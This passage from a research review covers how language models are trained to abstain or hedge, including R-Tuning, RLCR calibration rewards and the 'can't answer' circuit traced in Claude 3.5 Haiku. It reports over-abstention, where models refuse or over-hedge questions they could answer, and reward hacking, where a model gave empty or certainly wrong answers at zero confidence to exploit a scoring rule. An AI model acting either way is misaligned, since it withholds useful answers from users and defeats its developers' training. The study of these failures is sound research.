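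The model's abilities also change during training while the labels stay fixed, so an "I don't know" label may be out of date before training ends. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well and then retested it on MMLU. Among the questions on which it had started out weak, 69% improved. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because any increase in the probability of the right letter counted as an improvement. On open-ended trivia questions, only 12% to 23% improved. In R-Tuning's ParaRel results, ordinary fine-tuning also raised the number of right answers from 42 to 67 per 100 on questions that were not in the training set, but R-Tuning-R had labelled its training questions according to what the original model could do.

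Finally, a stock refusal is much easier to learn than thousands of separate facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why. When a training example concerns a fact the model has never met, nothing in the network helps it predict that particular answer. It can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. They describe the result as an intelligent "blind guess", the single distribution of answers *P* that gives the lowest total error over all the unfamiliar examples:

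$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the target answer for example *i*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how badly *P* predicts it. The formula doesn't include the question, so the model gives the same guess whatever it is asked. That guess is a plausible birthday if the targets are birthdays, or "I don't know" if every target is "I don't know".

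Kang and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. On new questions, the model answered well when the subject was familiar, and its answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

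They then trained three models on trivia. The first learned the correct answer to every question, and it made up more answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more of them. The third was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but attached to questions at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. A model therefore learns when to refuse from which training questions are labeled "I don't know", rather than from how many are.

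This explains both the success of R-Tuning and its drawback. Training a model to refuse unfamiliar questions changes its default from inventing an answer to declining. But unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and a model may have learned a fact about an obscure person whose name rarely appears in its training data. If the question is unfamiliar enough, the model can decline even though it has learned the answer.

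The balance of the training data also affects how readily models decline questions they could answer. An and colleagues kept the number of examples at 20,000 and varied the proportion that had real answers. As that proportion rose, the models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. The researchers concluded that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate both invented answers and over-abstention.

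### Attempts to repair it

Zhu and colleagues responded by discarding troublesome examples. Their method, CRaFT, first gives the model a short practice round of training and drops any unknown question on which it starts to improve. From the rest, it keeps the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown questions that it answers least consistently. They judged the results with a score that combines the percentage of right answers *c* and wrong answers *w* after training with the original percentages, marked 0:

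$$\text{score} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

Declining questions at random scores zero, because it reduces right and wrong answers in the same proportion. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 34.0 with CRaFT and 20.4 with the CRaFT paper's version of R-Tuning, which replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know".

A model can score higher even if it declines more of the questions it knows. With CRaFT, the model gave 53.3% right answers, down from 63.9% with the R-Tuning version, and its wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%. CRaFT avoided more wrong answers for each right answer it lost, but it produced fewer right answers in seven of the eight comparisons that Zhu and colleagues ran. When they trained Llama 3 on one set of trivia questions and tested it on the set of Google searches, CRaFT scored 0.4 and the R-Tuning version −0.1, so neither did noticeably better than declining at random.

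There is a stronger case that GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone*, reduces over-abstention. An and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe's predictions were barely better than chance near its boundary between known and unknown questions, with an AUROC below 0.6, so the researchers kept only the 25% of questions farthest from that boundary. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers to the known questions and "I don't know" for the unknown ones.

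The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning on Llama 3 8B. The answering score is high if the model still answers the known questions and its answers are correct. The declining score is high if the model declines the unknown questions and few known ones.

| Test questions | Answering: R-Tuning | Answering: GeoDe | Declining: R-Tuning | Declining: GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (as in training) | 77.3 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
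| Google searches | 47.0 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Science exams | 69.9 | 81.9 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 18.4 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

GeoDe improved answering on all four sets, with almost no loss in how well the model declined questions. With a second model, Qwen3 8B, the gains were smaller, and the answering score on science exams fell from 86.5 to 81.8.

A simpler filter achieved much of the same benefit. An and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, the combined score was 76.2 with this filter, compared with 75.0 with R-Tuning and 77.6 with GeoDe. Removing doubtful labels helps, but they tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, on short answers, and they say that over-abstention remains an inherent risk.

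A test from October 2026 supports that caution. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave models passages from the wiki for the video game Minecraft and asked them 1,000 questions about the game. Of these, 300 were about features added after the passages were written, so the right response was to admit not knowing. Trust-Align 7B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, did so on 90% of them, up from 57% before that training. But it attempted only 43% of the 700 answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B, which had no specific abstention training, admitted not knowing on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones.

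The comparison puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage because it had learned to answer only from the documents it was given, while this test also allowed answers from memory. Gemma is also newer and larger. Still, Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern in all three abstention-tuned models they tried. The training made the models more cautious, but they attempted fewer questions, and none struck a clearly better balance between the two than models without the training.

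### What a hedge would have kept

When a model declines a question, the user loses something only if the model had a useful answer to give. The ParaRel results give a minimum for how often it did. Of every 100 questions on familiar subject areas, R-Tuning-R answered 44 and declined 56, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model got 67 right. Even if that model was right on all 44 of the questions R-Tuning-R answered, its other 23 or so right answers must have come from the 56 that R-Tuning-R declined. A hedged guess such as "I think it's Paris" would therefore have been right on at least 40% of the declined questions. If the two models did equally well on the 44, the figure is about 50%.

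The Minecraft test gives a similar estimate. Trust-Align 7B declined 401 answerable questions, and the model it was built from scored 52% on them.

Under the illustrative values assigned to OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, hedging is better than abstaining when an answer has more than a 38% chance of being right. On familiar subjects, a hedged answer would therefore usually have served the user better than a refusal. The case is weaker on unfamiliar subjects, where the same reasoning suggests that at least 17% of hedged answers, and more likely about 27%, would have been right. Most would have been wrong, and a reader who ignored the hedges would be worse off than with no answer.

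Yang and colleagues' results also favour hedging, and their comparison is cleaner because two of the methods sorted the questions the same way. Adding a confidence phrase to the answers raised prudence from 47.7% to 58.9% and accuracy from 71.3% to 73.3%, while over-conservativeness rose by less than a percentage point. Learning to grade its confidence seems to have helped the model recognise what it didn't know. But Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the phrases were calibrated, so their results don't show that a reader could rely on "I'm absolutely certain".

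The main version of R-Tuning keeps the model's answer and only adds "I am unsure" to it. One drawback, which Kang and colleagues' account would predict, is that the model still practises giving specific answers to unfamiliar questions, so it presumably defaults to inventing an answer and attaching a warning. The warning also expresses only one degree of uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a numerical confidence would be more accurate.

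## Reinforcement learning that pays for accurate confidence

R-Tuning sets its labels in advance. With reinforcement learning, developers can instead have a program score the confidence a model states each time it answers, so the scores reflect the model's abilities as they change. But the usual reward for training reasoning models doesn't depend on confidence.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

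Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers commonly train them on questions whose answers a program can check, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. As on an accuracy benchmark, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know". A right answer also earns the same point whether the model gives it with high or low confidence. Mehul Damani, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that the model has "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

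*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning training affects abstention. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. On such questions, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. When a math problem lacked a necessary detail, the reasoning models often made one up.

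Both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written-out reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because it is an open model with a published version for each stage of post-training. Its abstention improved on most kinds of question as it learned from example answers and preference data, then got worse after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards.

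The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also found little over-abstention. When the models abstained, they were usually right to. But noticing that a question lacks a detail is different from doubting a half-remembered date, so this finding may not apply to factual recall. It may also not apply to newer models, since the newest ones they tested are from early 2025.

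More recent reasoning models are still overconfident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E2B, to state their confidence in their answers to a set of training questions. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and they stated high confidence for most of their wrong answers.

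### A reward for the right level of confidence

The remedy that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose is to include confidence in the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

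Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The final term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also benefits from finding the answer most likely to be right.

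For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

When an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty lowers the expected reward by 0.16, and so does claiming 20% confidence. In principle, then, RLCR discourages over-hedging as strongly as overconfidence. An assistant that gets a date right 99% of the time but claims 60% confidence loses about 0.15 in expected reward per answer. But stating 50% when 60% is accurate lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, so the model has little incentive to make fine distinctions in confidence.

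The reward must include the point for a right answer. With the Brier score alone, a perfectly calibrated answer would earn −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1 or 0, so a model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but 0% accurate.

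Some other scoring rules have the same loophole even with the point for accuracy. One is the logarithmic score, which sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. If it replaced the Brier score, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would earn more by giving an answer certain to be wrong, with zero confidence. In a small experiment, a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to do this and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score was 34.4% accurate. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not do this and was only slightly less accurate, so models don't always exploit the loophole.

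### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with several paragraphs and requires facts from two of them. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. They trained another version on 15,000 math problems. Each response contained the model's reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score.

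The table shows results for the model trained on HotpotQA. The six other datasets cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
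| **Six other datasets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error but gave up about one point of accuracy. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, which explains its AUROC of 0.50. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on the six other datasets, but on HotpotQA it reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose closer to the model's inflated confidence. MIT EECS's statement that it made calibration worse is therefore true only of the other six.

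The version trained on math problems gave similar results. Its accuracy on math nearly matched that of ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%), and its calibration error was lower (0.10 against 0.26).

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even with instructions to skip the analysis.

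Another experiment used a reward that gave half a point for "I don't know". When the trained model was later asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. This kind of reward trains the model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, not to distinguish 60% from 95%.

A model trained with RLCR can still invent answers. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the ordinarily trained model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave a different wrong name, but with 25% confidence, so a user would at least know to check.

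### Too doubtful on easy questions, too sure on hard ones

The averages don't show that the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA over-hedged on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It answered 91.3% of them correctly but had a calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for ordinary training. Calibration error includes both overconfidence and underconfidence, but overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of the error here because only 8.7% of the answers were wrong. The remaining 0.21 or more must come from underconfidence. The model's average confidence was therefore between 61% and 79%.

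SimpleQA shows the reverse. The RLCR model answered only 12.1% of these obscure questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.34 must have come mostly from overconfidence. Its confidence evidently varied too little between easy and hard questions. One likely reason is that it trained on questions it often got wrong. It answered 44.4% of similar questions correctly when tested on ones held back from training. GPT-3 had the same problem after training mainly on hard arithmetic.

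Damani and colleagues point out that the ordinarily trained model's good result on CommonsenseQA was a coincidence, since that model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. RLCR's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones there, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50. But someone who asked only easy questions would still have seen more unwarranted doubt after RLCR than after ordinary training.

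When Wang and colleagues applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, a newer model that already had reasoning training, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had also seen a weaker effect with this model on HotpotQA, where its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

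This happens because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses the model produces. In each round, the model writes several responses to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model almost never writes "30%", training can rarely reinforce that answer, even when it would have received a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that as the model uses a confidence value less often, the push towards or away from that value weakens proportionally.

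Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 answers is still 60%.

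The training set then includes equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model is trained to express high confidence as well as low. CalibSFT reduced calibration error and raised AUROC on 16 benchmarks and with five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. Neither measure shows how much of the gain came from removing unwarranted doubt.

### A final score or a marker along the way

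A model can also signal doubt while it is still reasoning. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a confidence score at the end of a response with a marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, that the model could insert at any doubtful step. They rewarded the score with 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward, since 1 − (1 − *q*)² equals 2*q* − *q*².

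The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of factual questions. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, but the model also became less confident in its right answers.

| Average stated confidence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 93% | about 56% |
| Wrong answers | 84% | 31% |

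Confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones, which widened the gap between them from 9 points to about 26 and made the confidence score more informative. But on easy questions, confidence in right answers fell too far. On TriviaQA, the model was right 68% of the time, but its average confidence was about 48%. Calibration error there barely changed, from 0.242 to 0.211, because training had turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a harder set that requires combining facts, the model was right 28% of the time, but its average confidence was still about 44%. The overall calibration error of 0.049 looks much better than either result because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when all the answers are pooled.

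The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. OpenAI ranks hedged and plain answers in the same order. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it, so the model should use the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%.

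After this training, the model marked about 82% of its wrong answers, up from 46%, and about 36% of its right answers, up from 3%. Only 15% of the marked answers were right, far below the 57% threshold, so the model didn't necessarily overuse the marker. But a user who ignored every marked answer would lose more than a third of the right ones.

Some of the markers were plainly unwarranted. Asked when England last won the World Cup, the model correctly gave 1966 and described the final. It then inserted the marker and added that the date of the last win wasn't clear, because England hadn't won since 1966.

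Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this overstates how much the model learned about the facts, because about 41% of its responses before training did not end with a clear answer line, and almost all of them did afterwards.

The two kinds of training affected the model's internal representations differently. Guo and colleagues compared these representations in the original and trained models at each layer, using a similarity measure on which 1 means the same geometry. After training on the confidence score, similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer, and the model's predictions changed mainly where it gave its confidence figure. The researchers conclude that the original model already had a rough signal of its own reliability, and that training improved how it turned this signal into a number.

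Training on the marker increasingly changed the later layers and also altered the model's predictions for the words around the marker. This suggests that the model had to form a new internal state to signal doubt in the middle of its reasoning. The overall size of the changes to the network was similar in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

In a further test, Guo and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at single points in its response. Replacing it at random points in the reasoning had more effect than replacing it at the confidence figure, which had almost none. Confidence therefore seems to build up over the whole response, although they call this evidence suggestive.

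An unwarranted signal of uncertainty causes one unnecessary search if the assistant uses it to decide when to search, but it casts doubt on a right answer if the assistant shows it to the user. When both models could search, the one trained on scores looked up 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right, while the one trained on markers looked up 61% and got 40.9% right.

### From numbers to phrases

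Most users see a model's sentences rather than its confidence scores. Asking a model to hedge where appropriate makes its wording only modestly more faithful to its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports an improvement of at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which uses ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question ten times. For each answer, a program checks what share of the other nine are consistent with it and chooses a matching confidence phrase, based on research into how people interpret these phrases. An answer gets "certain" above 90%, "very likely" from 80% to 90%, "likely" from 55% to 70%, "possible" from 40% to 55% and "impossible" at 10% or below, with other phrases in between. In one version a second model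 works the phrase into the sentence, and in the other the program adds it at the end.

Suppose the model dates Lovelace's notes to 1843 in seven of its ten answers and to three different years in the rest. Each "1843" agrees with six of the other nine answers, or 67%, so the researchers rewrite it as "It is likely that the notes came out in 1843." They don't need to know the correct date. They then train the model on all ten rewritten answers, so it learns to add suitable phrases without changing how often it gives each date.

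With phrases worked into the sentence, OLMo2 13B's faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure. With prompting alone, it reached 0.58. Faithfulness also rose on two other question sets, to 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points in either version.

The choice of phrases produces odd training examples for answers that the model gives only once. If only one of the ten answers is 1851, it agrees with none of the others, so the training example reads "It is impossible that the notes came out in 1851." After training, the model called its own answer "impossible" in 34% of its PopQA replies and "almost impossible" in another 20%. A reader would take such a sentence as a denial rather than an unsure guess. An answer given once in ten tries can be right, so "impossible" can express far too much doubt. "I don't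 know, but possibly 1851" would be clearer.

Eikema and colleagues also found that 94 of 932 answers had become less faithful after training. The largest drops were in answers where the model was confident but its new wording was too weak, so training had added some unwarranted hedges. The original model rarely hedged unprompted, so this experiment couldn't show whether the method would remove hedges from an assistant that uses too many. The main experiments with RLCR and the marker have the same limitation, because they also began with overconfident models.

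### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) handles the level of confidence separately from the wording. The model first learns to give a numerical confidence for each sentence, and another model then turns the numbers into hedges. The training also rewards the first model for judging how well it has monitored its own thinking (metacognition).

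The main reward is for faithfulness, with smaller rewards for accuracy, agreement between confidence and correctness, and following the required format. Including correctness matters because a model can be consistently wrong. If it wrongly dates the notes to 1845 every time, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would train it to call that date "certain", whereas a reward that includes correctness encourages it to express doubt.

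After each response, the model also predicts how faithful its confidence figures were. Suppose a response has four sentences, and the stated confidence is close enough to the model's internal confidence in three of them. The response's actual faithfulness is then 0.75. The quality of the model's prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})^2$$

A prediction of 0.95 gives *Z* = 0.96, and a prediction of 0.15 gives *Z* = 0.64. If the response is more faithful than the average for that question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + *Z*, here 1.96 or 1.64. Responses with below-average faithfulness don't get this multiplier, so a model can't gain by correctly predicting that it has done badly.

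In the second stage, another language model receives the response, a list of hedges suited to each sentence's confidence, and details such as the intended audience. It revises the whole text so that the hedges read naturally. A developer can change the style without repeating the training and avoid starting every sentence with "It is likely that".

Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks. They report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, while accuracy held steady. Their faithfulness measure counts a sentence as a failure if its confidence is too high or too low, so the training discourages both. But the 63% figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing unwarranted doubt. Human evaluators preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest competing method in an average of 96% of comparisons.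 They judged how varied, natural, helpful and suitable the hedges were, not whether the hedges fell on the sentences most likely to be wrong.

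## The default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Training can make an assistant decline or hedge more often, but its replies alone don't reveal how it chooses whether to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, makes that choice. Their evidence suggests that in a conversation the model declines by default and answers only when signs of familiarity suppress that default.

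### Finding features and changing them

A single neuron, or simple unit, in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a person's first name. They label a feature by collecting passages that activate it and checking what they have in common.

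Lindsey and colleagues trained a stand-in for Haiku's neurons with 30 million features. They used it to trace which features strengthened or weakened others before the model wrote a particular word. The stand-in is approximate, so each trace is a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested these hypotheses in Haiku itself by pushing the activity of a group of features above or below its normal level and checking whether the reply changed as predicted.

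### An invented name and a famous one

Michael Batkin is an invented person. When the researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it guessed pickleball, as a base model would. When they asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The trace of that apology has four steps:

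1. The question activates features that push the model to name a sport.
2. The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features. In other texts, these respond when an assistant lacks information or questions a user's premise. Every conversation has this format, so they appear to be active by default.
3. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.
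4. Nothing suppresses either group strongly enough, so the push to decline outweighs the push to name a sport.

The third step is different when the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan. His name activates features specific to him, and these activate "known answer" features, which respond to questions about things the model is likely to know. Both groups of features suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

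The measured activity fits this account. For Jordan, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were at 10% or less of their level for Batkin. But the "known answer" features were still active for Batkin, at 28% of their level for Jordan, so familiarity is a matter of degree even for a made-up person.

### Pushing the features up and down

The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* show the most likely first words of the reply before and after each change. The multipliers in this table show how strongly the researchers raised or lowered a group's activity.

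| Name | Change | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "known answer" +5 | "Chess" (51%), a refusal (9%) |
| Batkin | "can't answer" −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "unknown name" −20 | "Chess" (88%), a refusal (1%) |
| Jordan | none | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "can't answer" +20 | a refusal (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "known answer" −20 | words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
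| Jordan | "unknown name" +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most of these results support the proposed circuit. Boosting familiarity or suppressing the "can't answer" default made Haiku invent a sport for Batkin, and boosting the default made it more likely to decline than to name Jordan's sport.

The last row doesn't fit the idea that "unknown name" features promote refusal. Boosting them should have made Haiku more likely to refuse the question about Jordan, but the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% and the answer hardly changed. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

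### A familiar name and the wrong paper

Haiku also gave a false answer without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper. As with Batkin, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were inactive. For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited those "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

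The features therefore seem to respond to the name whether or not the model knows the particular fact. Once they suppress the default, the model still has to produce an answer, and a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such errors to Claude recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. That explanation is too narrow for this example, because Haiku evidently connected Karpathy with deep learning.

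The same failure could produce a wrong year for Ada Lovelace's notes, because her name is famous enough to suppress the default whether or not the model has learned the date. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* found the same bias towards fame in several assistants' stated confidence.

### Could the circuit withhold a known answer?

The circuit also suggests how an assistant could decline a question it is able to answer. A rarely mentioned name might activate the "known answer" features too weakly to suppress the default, even if the model had learned the relevant fact. This is an inference from the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues produced the error by intervening on the circuit, but they don't report a case where it occurred without intervention.

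In the clearest such intervention, the one on Jordan, boosting the "can't answer" features made a refusal the most likely reply. "Basketball" still had a probability of 34%, so the fact was available to the model when it declined.

Karpathy is a second example. In one reply shown in the paper's figures, Haiku gives the wrong title, corrects itself and then names a paper that Karpathy did co-write. Haiku could therefore give a right answer, which it withheld when the researchers induced a refusal. Batson's case is harder to classify because nobody checked whether Haiku had learned the title of any of his papers. When the researchers increased the "known answer" features fifteenfold, Haiku credited him with an invented book on business ethics. This suggests that it hadn't learned any, though such a large increase could also disrupt recall.

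Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, studied ordinary, unedited refusals in a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-12B, by asking it in Polish who various athletes were. The model refused to answer for about a quarter of the 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names produced a weaker internal sign of familiarity. That sign separated the refused names from the answered ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

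The inference predicts this pattern, but "well-known" describes the athletes' fame, not what Gemma had learned about them. When Gemma answered questions about the most popular tenth of a later set of Polish people and cities, it was correct only 25% of the time. Many of its refusals may therefore have been sensible.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 49% of the benchmark's questions about people, places and other entities. That refusal rate alone doesn't show how many the model could have answered or whether a similar circuit was responsible.

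### Recognition features in other models

The Haiku study built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It compared names for which the model got at least two facts right with names for which it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

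Boosting the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about a player who didn't exist. The effects in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

Gemma's features were identified in the base model, before it learned to refuse. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing signal of familiarity to refusal.

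Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about it. Weak familiarity could therefore make the model worse at recalling a fact, as well as more likely to decline. The Haiku traces couldn't show this effect because they don't explain the model's attention patterns.

Brzezinka extended the interventions to Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's internal state towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal and mostly produced broken text.

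Models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, also distinguished real names from invented ones internally, but the largest model in each family never refused in 1,600 answers. Recognising that a name is unfamiliar doesn't lead to a refusal unless training has connected that recognition to refusing.

### Models that answer by default

Some open models seem to have the opposite default to Haiku's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. In these models, a push towards answering builds up in the earlier layers, and a later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse it. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the questions that had no supported answer.

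Their questions differed from the ones about Batkin and Jordan. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary fact, so the two studies may describe different decisions. A small classifier that used the models' internal signals made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. At least some needless refusals therefore happen even though the network contains the information to avoid them.

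Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also found signs of answering by default. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of a set of obscure older questions wrong without refusing any of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. The model seems to have learned to refuse when a question mentions a recent year, a much cruder cue than an unfamiliar name.

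When Kazei steered the model away from refusing, most of its refusals turned into wrong answers, while answers that had been right stayed right. Few of those refusals can have replaced a correct answer, which is unsurprising because the questions were about events that weren't in the model's training data. The result doesn't rule out unnecessary refusals on older facts.

### Strong pushes and natural activity

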